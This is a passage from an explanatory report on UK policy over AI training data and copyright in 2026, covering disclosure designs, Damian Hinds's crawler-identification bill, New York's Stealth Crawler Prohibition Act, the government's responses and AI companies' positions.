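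The NMA has asked for file names and identifiers, which would make disclosure specific to individual works. If the identifier were a web address, the Financial Times could search for the water investigation and find out whether the company had copied it from the newspaper's site. The search might still miss a copy, because developers remove duplicates before training, and a company could have discarded the original and kept the version that a foreign newspaper bought and republished. If the company disclosed only an internal file name, such as "batch-0417", the newspaper could not tell which works the file contained.

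A two-tier duty would require AI firms to publish a list of their sources and give further details on request. The Financial Times, for example, would find its domain on the list and then ask the firm about particular articles. This would work best if the public list were complete. If it included only the largest sources, as the EU's does, a weekly paper left off the list might not know it had reason to ask.

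| Design | What the company discloses | What the owner of the water investigation would learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary | Main datasets and most-scraped domains | That the company scraped the newspaper's website, but not which articles |
| California summary | General description of datasets and their sources or owners | Probably only that the training material included copyright works |
| NMA request | File names and identifiers | Whether the article was there, if the identifiers are usable |
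| Two-tier duty | Public list of sources, with details on request | That the website was a source, then whether the article was there |

### Cost, trade secrets and small firms

The cost of a detailed list depends mostly on a company's records. If the company saved the web address of every page, it already has most of what it needs. Ten billion addresses of 100 characters each would take up about a terabyte, which is manageable for a company that trains large models, though a newspaper would need a search tool to use the list. Reconstructing an old model's sources from incomplete records could be far more expensive. Naming a crawler costs much less than either. The NMA argues that naming crawlers "imposes little burden on bot operators", according to InPublishing's *New bill targets anonymous bots that target UK websites*, and that responsible operators already do it.

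AI companies also have a legitimate interest in secrecy. The choice and mix of training material affect a model's quality, and a competitor could learn from a full list. Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times wanted to know only what data went into a model, but that list may itself be the trade secret. A two-tier duty answers this objection better, since competitors would see only website names, while each publisher could ask about its own articles. Some companies may fear that disclosure would help people sue them, but that is hardly a reason for Parliament to let them withhold the information.

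Another difficulty is that a single web page might contain works with different owners, such as a staff reporter's article, an agency photograph, a freelancer's chart and an email whose author owns the copyright. An AI company could not reliably work out who owns what, and even Getty struggled to prove its title to some of its pictures. A duty to name the owner of every work would therefore be much harder to obey than the NMA's request for file names, which largely avoids the problem because the company would identify the page it copied and leave the owners to come forward.

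Small AI firms may not know everything their models were trained on. A London start-up that fine-tunes an American model can list the articles it added, but it may not know what the original developer used. A UK law could limit the start-up's duty to the material it added, or let it disclose less, as the EU does. Publishers can point out that some of them are small too. A local newspaper has no staff to investigate which companies are copying its work, and would probably gain more from a searchable list than the Financial Times would.

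Ministers want any transparency rules to avoid "disproportionate effects on AI development or deployment in the UK". In March 2026 they proposed to watch how other countries' rules worked and to develop best practice with industry and experts. This work would inform any later legislation. They would consider giving a regulator oversight of transparency only if they decided to legislate. In January 2026, Out-Law reported, Liz Kendall and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, had admitted to a parliamentary committee that nobody had yet found a workable way to provide transparency about training data.

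### The Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill

Hinds's bill avoids most of these problems because it does not cover training data. Hinds, a former minister, sits on the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee. His bill is a ballot bill, which means he was one of the backbench MPs who won priority in an annual draw for the limited time available to their bills.

The bill would require anyone running a bot that systematically accesses and copies content from UK websites to declare who they are, how to contact them and what they want the content for, such as search indexing or AI training. "This isn't heavy-handed regulation," Hinds said. The press release quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Bots* says the bill would not regulate AI models, change copyright law or determine how operators use the data they collect. An AI company could therefore declare that it was collecting the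 water investigation for training, copy it and comply with the bill. The Financial Times would still need to block the crawler or rely on copyright.

The bill would also protect many businesses outside journalism. Hinds said it would help website owners "from online retailers to local newspapers", and the NMA's chief executive, Theo Bamber, said thousands of other businesses would gain the same rights as news publishers. This breadth gives the bill more potential supporters, but it would also require more harmless crawlers to identify themselves.

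The bill's long title, which states its purpose, also provides for "the registration of operators of specified automated online software", according to UK Parliament. The word "specified" suggests that the duty would apply only to listed types of software, not to every program that opens a web page. If the register were public, a newspaper could check crawlers against it and block any that were missing. However, Hinds and the NMA talked mostly about declarations, and did not explain in their published statements who would keep the register or what operators would have to do to join it.

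Enforcement is just as unclear. Parliament had not published the bill's text when Out-Law and Wiggin wrote about it, and public descriptions of the bill mention no regulator, fine or right for publishers to sue. The bill will achieve little without an effective penalty, because it is aimed at operators who already choose to hide. Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Out-Law that finding a bot's true operator and pursuing a remedy abroad would probably remain "complex and resource-intensive". She also warned that publishers could bear the burden of compliance while the worst operators escaped.

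Her colleague Cerys Wyn Davies thought that knowing the extent of unauthorised scraping would also help the government gather the evidence it says it lacks. But she added that the effects of scraping could be dealt with only if lawmakers clarified copyright and endorsed workable licensing.

#### The bot-traffic figures

In the campaign for the bill, the NMA says that bots now generate more web traffic than people do, and that website owners don't want or can't verify 99% of this bot traffic. Tobitt traces the 99% to a report by Fastly, a cloud network that also sells tools for managing bots. But Fastly put bots at 49% of website traffic, so the NMA may have used a different source for its claim that bots generate more traffic than people.

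The 99% figure combines unwanted bots with unverifiable ones, so it could include a harmless research crawler whose operator never registered it. It doesn't mean that 99% of bots are stealing articles, or that AI companies run all the bots in that 99%.

The NMA also said that AI bot traffic rose by 300% in 2025, which would mean it quadrupled. It said traffic from AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, rose by almost 8,000%, to about 80 times its earlier level. The announcement, as carried by InPublishing, named no source for either figure. An 80-fold rise is possible if agent traffic barely existed a year earlier, but we can infer little from it about the current volume.

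The campaign also estimates that the worldwide trade in scraped content is worth $1 billion. According to Tobitt, that figure came from Matthew Scott Goldstein, a media consultant citing data from a company called Mordor. It describes a market of scrapers and brokers, so British publishers' losses could be much smaller or larger. These weaknesses do not undermine the argument for making bots identify themselves, which depends on publishers being unable to tell who is visiting. But ministers could not use the figures to work out what the bill would be worth.

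#### Second reading

Out-Law asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology whether ministers backed the bill, but reported no answer. UK Parliament listed the second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 16 October 2026. MPs may not reach every private member's bill listed for a Friday, and a single objection can stop one they have not had time to debate.

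Press Gazette's report that day on the newspaper bosses' letter to Andy Burnham said only that the second reading was due. It is unclear whether the debate took place, and the bill does not appear to have progressed by early December.

### New York's bill against stealth crawlers

New York's legislature has gone further. On 5 June 2026 it passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which the state's broadcasters and news publishers had lobbied for. The bill still needed the approval of the governor, Kathy Hochul, so the headline of Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026) was premature. The law firm Clark Hill predicted in *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) that she would probably wait until after the November election. She had not signed it by 13 October, according to Martinez,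 Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) in *Web Scraping Digest*, and does not appear to have signed or vetoed it since.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), would require a crawler that visits a news site to identify its software, the version and the company behind it. This information would go in its user-agent string, the short text a program sends to identify itself to a website, such as "ArchiveBot/2.1, Example AI Ltd". The operator would also have to disclose every purpose for which it could use the content, in a format the publisher can access.

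That last requirement is demanding because a company that collects articles for search today may not know what products it will build from them in three years. If it listed every possible use, the declaration would be so broad that publishers could not tell search from training. Martinez and colleagues doubt that a user-agent string could hold all the necessary information, although the bill seems to let operators state their purposes elsewhere.

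An operator would break the law by using an undisclosed crawler in a way that would damage, impair or burden a news site, or cause it economic harm. Only the state's attorney general could sue, seeking an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The attorney general would not have to prove that anyone had been injured. Martinez and colleagues point out that the bill does not specify how the attorney general would identify harmful uses, or whether a single crawl counts as one violation. The final text gives publishers no right to sue under the act, although an early Press Gazette report suggested that they could recover damages.

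Publishers would get a different power, to ask a court clerk for a subpoena before starting any lawsuit. The subpoena would order a service provider, such as an internet company, to identify an alleged violator. This addresses Dennis's worry about finding a crawler's operator. If the Financial Times saw an unidentified crawler copying its investigations, it could try to trace the crawler's internet address to a customer, then write to that customer or sue for copyright infringement. A subpoena would help much less if the address belonged to a provider outside the United States that ignored it.

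New York's bill might benefit British publishers directly, because it covers news sites with at least 1,000 monthly users in the state, wherever they are headquartered. The larger British newspapers should easily meet that test. Hinds's bill is broader because it would protect all kinds of UK websites, not only news sites. But New York's bill specifies a penalty and a way to identify operators, and Hinds and the NMA have not described either for theirs.

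The idea is also spreading in Washington, where three members of the House of Representatives introduced a Stealth Bot Prohibition Act in late July. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body separate from the NMA, wrote the bill. AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission* describes the bill as bipartisan. Martinez and colleagues consider it broader than New York's in both scope and prohibitions.

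### The case for anonymous crawlers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, thinks these laws target the wrong problem. In *“Stealth Crawlers” Are Not a Threat to the Open Web* (2026), EFF argues that the real problem is crawlers that visit too often and overload servers, whether or not they identify themselves. Websites could limit aggressive crawling by technical means without forcing everyone else to identify themselves.

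Some useful work requires crawlers that don't identify themselves. When The Markup, a non-profit news site, investigated whether Amazon favoured its own brands over better-rated competitors, its crawlers presented themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers so that reporters could see what shoppers saw. ProPublica used a similar tool to show that Amazon steered customers towards more expensive products. If either had declared its identity and purpose, Amazon could have blocked it or shown it different results. EFF adds that security professionals monitor the web anonymously for threats, and that its Privacy Badger tool crawls sites to find hidden trackers.

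EFF also fears retaliation against researchers. It cites Facebook, which closed the accounts of researchers who were automatically collecting data to study misinformation on the platform, and told them to withdraw findings they had already published. A news publisher could likewise block an academic studying errors in its reporting. Under New York's bill, the publisher could also seek a subpoena to identify her without first showing that she had done any harm.

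EFF and other civil society groups asked Hochul to veto the bill. In a letter quoted in *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject* (Alajaji and Noble, 2026), they objected to publishers' "unchecked authority" to obtain subpoenas. Internet Archive (2026) also called for a veto, even though AI crawlers strain its servers. It complained that the bill would not help Wikipedia and other overloaded sites outside the news business. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the definition of a crawler would cover price-comparison tools, search indexing, security scanners and accessibility services.

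Publishers' arguments for the bill mostly concern a different problem. News/Media Alliance's *NY Passes Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* calls it a "simple, common sense solution". In the same announcement, Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, said stealth crawlers let companies benefit from publishers' investment "without consent or transparency". Her statement predates EFF's objections and does not address the examples of research and investigative journalism. But limiting how often crawlers visit would not resolve her complaint, because a crawler that fetches one exclusive an hour puts no strain on a server and can still supply a chatbot with the newspaper's best stories.

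The two Amazon investigations are stronger evidence against Hinds's bill than against New York's. New York's bill would require disclosure only from crawlers visiting news sites, so The Markup could still have examined Amazon anonymously. Hinds wants to protect online retailers too, so unless his bill exempted such work, a British reporter using the same method on a UK shopping site might have to tell the shop who she was and what she was looking for.

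Parliament could exempt journalists, academics and security researchers, or let them register confidentially with a regulator instead of identifying themselves to every site. Publishers would worry that commercial scrapers might pose as researchers, as some now pose as Google. A confidential register would make that harder because the regulator could check applicants, but someone would have to pay for the checks and decide who counts as a journalist.

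## How has the government responded since February 2026?

Ministers do not appear to have commented publicly on SPUR. The UK government did not name the coalition in the overview of its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, or in the summary of the economic impact assessment published the same day. In the report, it dropped the opt-out plan, left the law on AI training unchanged and promised several further pieces of work, at least one of which was late by October.

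In the impact assessment, the UK government listed "coordination failure" among the reasons a licensing market might not develop. AI companies may not adopt a disclosure method because nobody has agreed a standard, and the lack of coordination discourages anyone from investing in one. SPUR's founders had set out to solve this problem, and publishers could help by writing common standards together. But other bodies were writing standards too, so the passage doesn't show that officials had SPUR in mind.

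### The Lords committee's recommendations

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on 6 March 2026, eight days after SPUR's launch and twelve days before the government's own report. Its thirteen members had heard from 21 witnesses, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026). They recommended a "licensing-first" approach, in which AI developers would get permission before using copyright work, and made five main recommendations:

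- rule out a commercial text and data mining (TDM) exception with an opt-out
- protect people against unauthorised digital replicas, which are AI imitations of someone's face or voice, and against harmful output "in the style of" a particular creator
- make transparency mandatory for AI developers
- create the conditions for a fair licensing market that includes smaller creators
- give priority to sovereign AI models, broadly meaning models under British control

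On transparency, the committee wanted more detail than the summaries the EU requires. With that detail, the Financial Times might have learned whether a company had trained on its water investigation, not just that the company had scraped its website.

Ministers replied on 15 May in the UK government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026). They confirmed that they no longer preferred the opt-out plan, but the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* that they had not ruled out a broad exception. The response did not include the public promise not to change copyright law that the News Media Association (NMA) had asked for.

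The committee had also wanted ministers to tell commercial AI developers plainly that they must license the work they train on. Ministers wrote instead that developers "must seek permission and acquire licences" unless they can show that an existing exception applies. This is a fair summary of current law. It gives publishers some help because it suggests that a company relying on an exception should have to justify it, but it doesn't help them against a company that copied their work outside the UK, for example in Virginia.

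The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had asked for a legal duty on transparency, but ministers offered best practice instead. Its chair, Baroness Keeley, objected that "only a mandatory framework will create the level playing field" needed for responsible training. She was happier with the government's response on the opt-out. In the committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), she called the opt-out unworkable and unfair to individual copyright owners.

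### What ministers decided in March

The UK government wrote in the March 2026 report that option 3, a broad exception with an opt-out, was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and the speed of change in AI and in other countries' laws. The proposal had few committed supporters on either side of the debate. Some AI companies and researchers had also disliked it because they thought it was stricter than the rules abroad.

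Ministers adopted neither of the other two options for changing the law. Option 2, a broad exception with no opt-out, would have gone further in the direction that most respondents opposed. Option 1 would have required licences in all cases, including for models that companies trained abroad and then offered in Britain. The decision left existing copyright law in place, which is roughly what Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times had asked MPs for in February 2025, but without the transparency measures he wanted to add to it.

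A future minister could revive the opt-out without contradicting the report. Ministers said only that they would not reform copyright until they were confident that the reform would reward owners fairly and give AI developers access to high-quality material. The government acknowledged that there was no consensus on how to achieve both.

Ministers decided to keep watching other countries and their courts on the question of models trained abroad. This leaves the largest gap in publishers' rights open, because publishers still have to rely mainly on American law against companies that train their models in the United States.

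Ministers also decided not to intervene in the licensing market "at this stage". Many copyright owners had asked them not to intervene, but had also wanted transparency rules, which ministers put off. The government still planned to continue with the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for licensing digitised cultural and creative works. The exchange could help an organisation with a valuable archive and no sales team, though it would not oblige any AI company to buy licences.

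Ministers proposed to develop best practice on training data transparency with industry and experts, as they later told the Lords. A voluntary code works best on companies that already want to cooperate and gives a company that hides its crawlers little reason to stop. The government took a similar approach to technical standards. It supported tools developed by the market and kept the need for regulation under review, although it accepted that compliance with existing tools was a problem.

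The government's most definite proposal was to remove the copyright protection that the UK has given since 1988 to computer-generated works with no human author. That protection has little to do with AI training. A newspaper would probably lose its copyright in a football report that software wrote from match data without a journalist, but it would keep its copyright in an article that a reporter wrote with an AI tool's help. The loss to news publishers would be small, but it would grow if they automated more of their output.

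### Could a narrower exception cover news summaries?

Ministers said in March that they would consider "other potential policy approaches". One possibility is a narrower exception for scientific research or uses that benefit the public. Some respondents had argued that exceptions would help universities, researchers and scientists use AI. The NMA has already warned that a research exception could be worse than the opt-out plan.

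The existing research exception covers only non-commercial work. A wider one might let a drug company copy thousands of newspaper articles to look for early reports of a side effect. Supporters of an exception have their best case in uses like this, where the company would have no need to republish the articles.

It would be hard to describe a chatbot's summary of the water investigation as research by its operator. The operator fetches the article to tell a reader what is in it, which is also why the reader would have gone to the Financial Times. Even if the operator had trained its model under a research exception, fetching the article would make a fresh copy that needed a separate legal basis. If the answer repeated several paragraphs, an exception for analysis probably wouldn't cover that either.

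A public-interest exception is harder to predict. An AI company could rightly argue that the public benefits from knowing what a water company's directors did. But newspapers publish investigations for the same reason, and if a competitor could take them for free, there could be fewer investigations to summarise. Ministers have said that any reform must protect owners against unfair use, so they would find such a broad exception difficult to defend.

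Training is the bigger danger for publishers, because AI companies could describe it as research unless the law defined "research" tightly. The NMA's warning therefore makes more sense for archives than for daily news. Ministers do not appear to have published any proposed wording.

### What the impact assessment could and could not estimate

In the impact assessment required by the 2025 Act, the UK government described the likely effects of all four options but put no monetary value on their costs or benefits and did not name a preferred option. Officials said the evidence and the international context were changing too quickly.

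| Option | Likely effect on creative industries | Likely effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Do nothing | The licensing market, still in its early stages, expands | Copyright remains a significant constraint on training general-purpose models in the UK |
| 1: Licensing in all cases | Owners may sell more licences and earn more | Some foreign developers may delay their models or leave the UK market |
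| 2: Broad exception | Investment in new work may fall | The best option for AI firms, though other barriers could limit the gain |
| 3: Exception with opt-out | Uncertain, because it depends on how many owners opt out and whether the opt-out works | The UK becomes more attractive than it is today, but less so than under option 2 |

Most of the assessment's many figures describe the size of the industries. The creative industries contributed £146 billion to the economy in 2024, measured by gross value added (GVA), the value of what an industry produces minus the goods and services it uses up. The AI sector contributed about £12 billion. The two figures are not directly comparable because the creative total includes £62 billion from software and computer services, a category that contains many AI firms. Excluding that category, the creative total is £84 billion, which still covers advertising,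 film and much else besides journalism.

Officials also wrote that the AI sector could contribute between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030. They assumed that it would grow by 10% to 40% a year, like earlier technologies with many uses. At those rates, £12 billion would grow to between about £21 billion and £90 billion in six years. The range therefore comes from the assumed growth rate and doesn't show how much a copyright exception would add.

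The largest estimate is for the use of AI across the whole economy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimates that adopting AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, which officials converted into an extra £55–140 billion of gross value added in 2030. Most of this gain could presumably come from models trained abroad. The estimate matters for copyright mainly under option 1, because officials warned that a strict rule might lead some developers to withhold their models from British users. They did not estimate how many would. The warning is plausible for a small developer with few British customers, but less so for the largest developers, which would give up a valuable market.

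Officials knew of no frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) that any company had trained in a British data centre. But people in Britain help design such models, and this work contributed about £2 billion in 2024. Those jobs exist under current copyright law, because designing a system involves much less copying than training it. This weakens the case for any copyright exception that ministers might justify as a way to attract training. An exception might bring training to Britain as well, but energy prices, chips and other countries' laws would also matter.

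The evidence about creators was no stronger. Officials cited a survey in which 99% of creators said that AI companies had scraped their work without consent. In another survey they cited, by an organisation that collects royalties for artists, only 22% had identified the use of their work in training and 63% were unsure. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap between their results is so large that neither is a good basis for estimating how much unlicensed copying has cost.

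Officials commissioned research on how creative businesses handle AI licensing, and planned to collect evidence on how copyright affects particular parts of the AI sector. If ministers decide to legislate, they will have to publish a full impact assessment alongside the bill. A new copyright exception or a new duty on AI firms would therefore probably take a long time, even if the government had already decided to introduce it.

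### Did SPUR influence the reversal?

Ministers published the March 2026 report 20 days after SPUR launched, but they had set the date long before the launch. UK Parliament published a ministerial update in December 2025 that gave 18 March as the deadline, and Ian Murray repeated the date in a written answer two days before the report came out. Kendall (2026), then the technology secretary, told Parliament on 18 March that the report fulfilled a commitment under the 2025 Act.

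Newspapers had already campaigned against the opt-out in February 2025, and only 3% of respondents to the consultation had preferred it. By December 2025 ministers no longer described it as their preference. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026) records that Kendall and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, answered peers' questions about copyright on 13 January 2026. The five founders announced SPUR more than six weeks later.

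Gregor Pryor, a managing partner at the law firm Reed Smith, told TechRound that the "steady opposition campaign" seemed to have worked. He is probably right, although ministers also had to consider complaints from AI developers and a shortage of evidence. If so, some of SPUR's founders deserve some credit for their separate efforts. The Guardian and the Telegraph joined the newspaper campaign, and the Financial Times lobbied MPs.

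SPUR had not asked ministers to drop the exception. Its founders may have raised the subject privately, and its launch may have made it slightly more awkward for ministers to disappoint publishers that month. But the report would have been largely complete by then, and the reasons ministers gave for their decision all predate the coalition.

### A new prime minister and three departments

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and reorganised the departments that dealt with AI. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had shared responsibility for the consultation, and dismissed Kendall, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026). The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) presented the reorganisation as a way to put technology policy where it could have the most direct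 effect.

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government, took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute. Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’* reported that Burnham also announced an AI Taskforce to lead the overall strategy. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The culture department gained responsibility for digital policy.

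Copyright and AI could plausibly belong to any of the three:

- Kanishka Narayan, at the Cabinet Office, is the minister for AI. World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* reported that the omission of intellectual property from his appointment had led to calls for stronger representation of the subject in government.
- Chris McDonald, at the business department, became the intellectual property minister in August, according to World IP Review's *UK appoints ex-engineer as new intellectual property Minister*. In a letter to MPs, McDonald (2026) gave his title as minister for science, innovation and investment.
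- Ian Murray, at the culture department, is the minister for creative industries, media and online safety.

Narayan has said more about safety than about copyright. In a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee on 23 September, he wrote that the government's "overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people" and that it was continuing to consider the full range of interventions (Narayan, 2026). He did not mention copyright, but the committee was planning a hearing on trust and AI security, so the omission is not very revealing.

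The division could affect what publishers get. A culture minister hears constantly from newspapers, musicians and film-makers, an AI minister hears more from technology companies, and a business minister has to listen to both. By mid-August, Keeley (2026) was already appealing directly to the new Prime Minister in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*.

### The August reply on training data

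On 27 August, the business department signed the government's reply to Phelan's petition for a legal duty to disclose the copyright works used in AI training. This is the clearest sign that the department was in charge. The petition needed 10,000 signatures to get a reply and 100,000 to be considered for a debate in Parliament. It had 10,463 some time after the reply appeared.

Ministers neither accepted nor rejected the proposed duty. They said they were examining what information would be useful to copyright owners, what AI developers could reasonably provide, and how disclosure might help with licensing and enforcement. This would form part of a review of how creators can control the use of their work online. It would then inform a decision on whether the government should act, including by creating the duty Phelan wanted.

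These are sensible questions, and the differences between the designs used abroad show they are hard. But ministers had been asking them since December 2024, and one of the four working groups they set up in 2025 dealt with information and transparency. By August 2026 the government still had no view on how detailed a disclosure should be.

Ministers also said they would change copyright law only if they were confident that the changes were workable and would "support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy". Their own impact assessment suggests that this test would be hard to meet, because option 1 might help publishers and hold back AI, while option 2 might do the reverse. If ministers apply the test strictly to both sides, they will probably leave copyright law alone. That would suit publishers who mainly feared an exception, but not those who want the law to apply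 to models trained abroad.

A transparency duty has a better chance of passing because it would not change who needs permission, and a modest one might cost AI companies little. Ministers could also introduce one before copyright exceptions are agreed, although they resisted doing so while the 2025 Act was going through Parliament.

### Dinenage's six questions

Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, had taken up the issue well before the autumn. In *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), an interview for ALCS, which collects royalties for writers, she said the "depth and breadth" of creators' concerns had struck her.

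On 13 October 2026 she sent Murray six questions and asked for answers by 30 October. In her letter, which the House of Commons published, she first asked which minister and department were responsible. The business department had signed the reply to the petition, but she evidently still found this unclear. She noted that the culture department had promised only to work with others on the subject.

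Her second question was what the culture department's ministers and officials were doing to make sure that the government's AI strategy reflected copyright and creators' interests. The Cabinet Office now runs that strategy, so Murray would have to influence colleagues in another department. The other four questions were mostly about work that ministers had promised the Lords in May.

| Promised work | When ministers expected it | What Dinenage asked | Last known position |
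|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation on digital replicas | Summer 2026 | When will it begin? | Still awaited on 13 October |
| Taskforce on labelling AI-generated content | Interim report in autumn 2026 | What progress has it made, and is the report still due? | Ministers said in August that work on labelling was under way |
| Review of how creators control their work online, including best practice on transparency | No date | When will ministers publish it? | In progress in August, still awaited on 13 October |
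| Working group for smaller creative organisations | No date | What is the government doing for collective licensing, including for smaller creators? | Ministers were setting it up in August |

It is unclear whether Murray replied by 30 October, or whether any of the four pieces of work was complete by early December. The consultation on digital replicas had missed its original date. Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) reported that on 30 November Dench, Blanchett and other actors signed an open letter from the actors' union Equity calling for "personality rights" against unauthorised deepfakes. Ministers had said in March that they would consider such a right.

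The review of creator control matters most to news publishers because it covers technical standards as well as transparency. Ministers could use it to recommend a legal duty, endorse a voluntary standard or conclude that no intervention is needed. The review has no publication date, so SPUR and its founders can't tell whether to wait for it. The newspaper bosses who wrote to Burnham in October asked him to back Damian Hinds's bill on crawlers, which he could do before the review is finished.

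## How have AI firms responded?

AI companies answered the government's consultation at length but have said very little in public about SPUR. OpenAI wanted a broad copyright exception with no opt-out. Google accepted an opt-out but denied that it should lead to payment. But both companies have paid the Financial Times and the Guardian for some uses of their journalism.

### Answers to SPUR

None of the large AI companies appears to have commented publicly on SPUR's launch in February 2026. The coalition made its first specific request in June, when it published a draft standard for reporting how AI systems use news. A company that complied would tell the publisher about each use as it happened, according to Press Gazette's *SPUR publishes common language for tracking AI use of publisher content*. SPUR invited AI developers to criticise the draft.

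Digiday's *WTF is SPUR's publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* reports that Microsoft attended a feedback event in London. In July, David Buttle, a consultant who helped design the standard, told the journalist Ulrike Langer about "super interesting conversations with the largest players", but would not name them. A month later, SPUR told its members that it was still talking to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, according to the Independent Media Association.

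In October SPUR invited five companies to join a new advisory board on AI licensing. *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google told Digiday it "frequently" engages with SPUR and other associations, and that the other four did not reply. None had confirmed it would take part, and it is unclear whether any has joined since.

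In the table, a dash means that nothing appears to be public.

| Company | Its own public response | Contact reported by SPUR or the press |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Said it "frequently" engages with SPUR | Discussions; invited to the board |
| OpenAI | — | Discussions; invited to the board |
| Anthropic | — | Discussions; invited to the board |
| Microsoft | — | Attended the London event; invited to the board |
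| Meta | — | Invited to the board |
| Amazon | — | — |
| Perplexity | — | — |

Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, said OpenAI had not commented on the standard, although "they are aware of it". He said AI companies might be in no hurry because they can get articles quickly through scraping and grounding services such as Exa and Parallel, which offer free credits, while negotiating a licence takes much longer. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have started to produce their own reports on how they use content, which may suit them better than a standard that publishers wrote.

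### What they told the government

Tech Monitor reported that OpenAI and Google chose not to give evidence to the Commons science committee, which then asked for their consultation responses. The two companies disagreed about the opt-out.

OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) backed option 2, the broad exception with no opt-out, but suggested three conditions. Developers would have to obtain their copies lawfully, use them only for training, and take reasonable steps to stop their models producing infringing material. OpenAI worried that if most copyright owners used an opt-out, the result would resemble the existing law with extra compliance costs.

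Google (2025) called option 2 the most competitive but asked for an amended option 3. Its version would have kept the opt-out, limited the transparency duties and added an exception for commercial research. The NMA later warned ministers against such an exception.

Google also wrote that "training on the open web must be free". It said that publishers could refuse to let companies train on their articles, but that refusing did not entitle them to payment. This was awkward for ministers, who had argued that publishers would opt out and then sell licences. If the Financial Times opted out and Google trained on other material instead, the newspaper would earn nothing.

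Other companies took similar positions. Microsoft told a Lords committee that businesses should not need a licence to analyse content they could lawfully access. Anthropic reportedly favoured a broad exception too, and Meta reportedly wanted robots.txt to be the signal for opting out. The Startup Coalition, which represents smaller companies, preferred option 2, as did OpenUK (2025), which promotes open technology. OpenUK warned that a stricter rule would leave the UK at a disadvantage to the United States and Singapore.

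None of the large companies appears to have responded publicly to the government's report of 18 March 2026. The technology trade body techUK (2026) had objected to the Lords committee's recommendations earlier that month. It said more clarity about text and data mining would help the UK attract investment, including in fine-tuning. The government left the law unchanged, which did not provide that clarity but spared AI companies the licensing rules and transparency duties they had opposed.

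### Do models keep copies?

AI companies argue that training extracts patterns from works without storing the works themselves. Google says a model learns how fragments of words relate to one another across all the training material, and that "there are no copies of content in the model itself". It calls this a "non-expressive" use, meaning that nobody reads or enjoys the works as a result. OpenAI added that there is currently no way to remove what a model has learned from a particular work, so an opt-out should affect only future training.

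The High Court accepted a version of this argument in the Getty case. But the Munich court found that an OpenAI model had memorised song lyrics, so the argument does not hold for every work. Roxanne Carter, who handles intellectual property policy at Google, told peers in January 2026 that there had been "rare" cases of memorisation when models first came out. *Google IP boss* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that she said output filters and other controls had since improved matters. A filter can stop a chatbot from printing a memorised passage, but it does not remove it from the model.

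Google is probably right that the finished model contains no usable copy of most news articles. Publishers can reply that training still required copies, and Google concedes that training may involve temporary copying "in a technical sense". Google's argument is therefore stronger as a reason to change UK law than as a defence under the current law.

It also does little to justify retrieval, which involves a new copy of the article. Google cited the Guardian as a publisher that had blocked AI training and still appeared in search results. But the control the Guardian used, Google-Extended, did not keep articles out of AI Overviews. The Financial Times had complained to peers in October 2024 that Google-Extended did not cover retrieval, according to Google's *Response to Financial Times letter of 18th October* (2024). When peers asked Carter whether publishers could opt out of AI Overviews,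 she said Google was still discussing this with the Competition and Markets Authority. The authority has since required Google to let publishers opt out.

Google had a better argument about price. A model needs billions of examples, so no single article makes much difference, and it is hard to work out what each one is worth. Suppose an article were worth a hundredth of a penny for training. A newspaper with a million articles would be owed £100, less than a lawyer would charge to read the contract. However, each article would still be worth something, and publishers may be selling something other than volume. Alessandro De Zanche, a consultant who used to work at News UK, told Digiday that they were selling accuracy, provenance and reliability. Those qualities matter more when a chatbot answers a question about the day's news.

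### Would training move abroad?

OpenAI argued that companies build where the law clearly permits AI development. It had just announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure in the United States, and said that fair use and other exceptions in American copyright law had helped make the plan possible. Google wrote that it was "no coincidence" that AI had taken root in countries with flexible copyright rules.

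There is some evidence for this. *Permission to Learn*, a paper by the British think tank Onward, points out that even Stability AI, a London company, trains its models abroad. The UK government also expects permissive copyright law to encourage companies to develop models in a country, although it says other factors matter too.

But the United States also has more investors, chips and data centres, so it is unclear how much of its lead is due to copyright law. Japan and Singapore have permissive exceptions, and neither has produced an AI developer as large as OpenAI or Google. OpenAI's own history is mixed evidence. In 2023 it chose the UK for its first international office, partly to hire researchers and engineers there, despite the copyright law that it wanted ministers to change.

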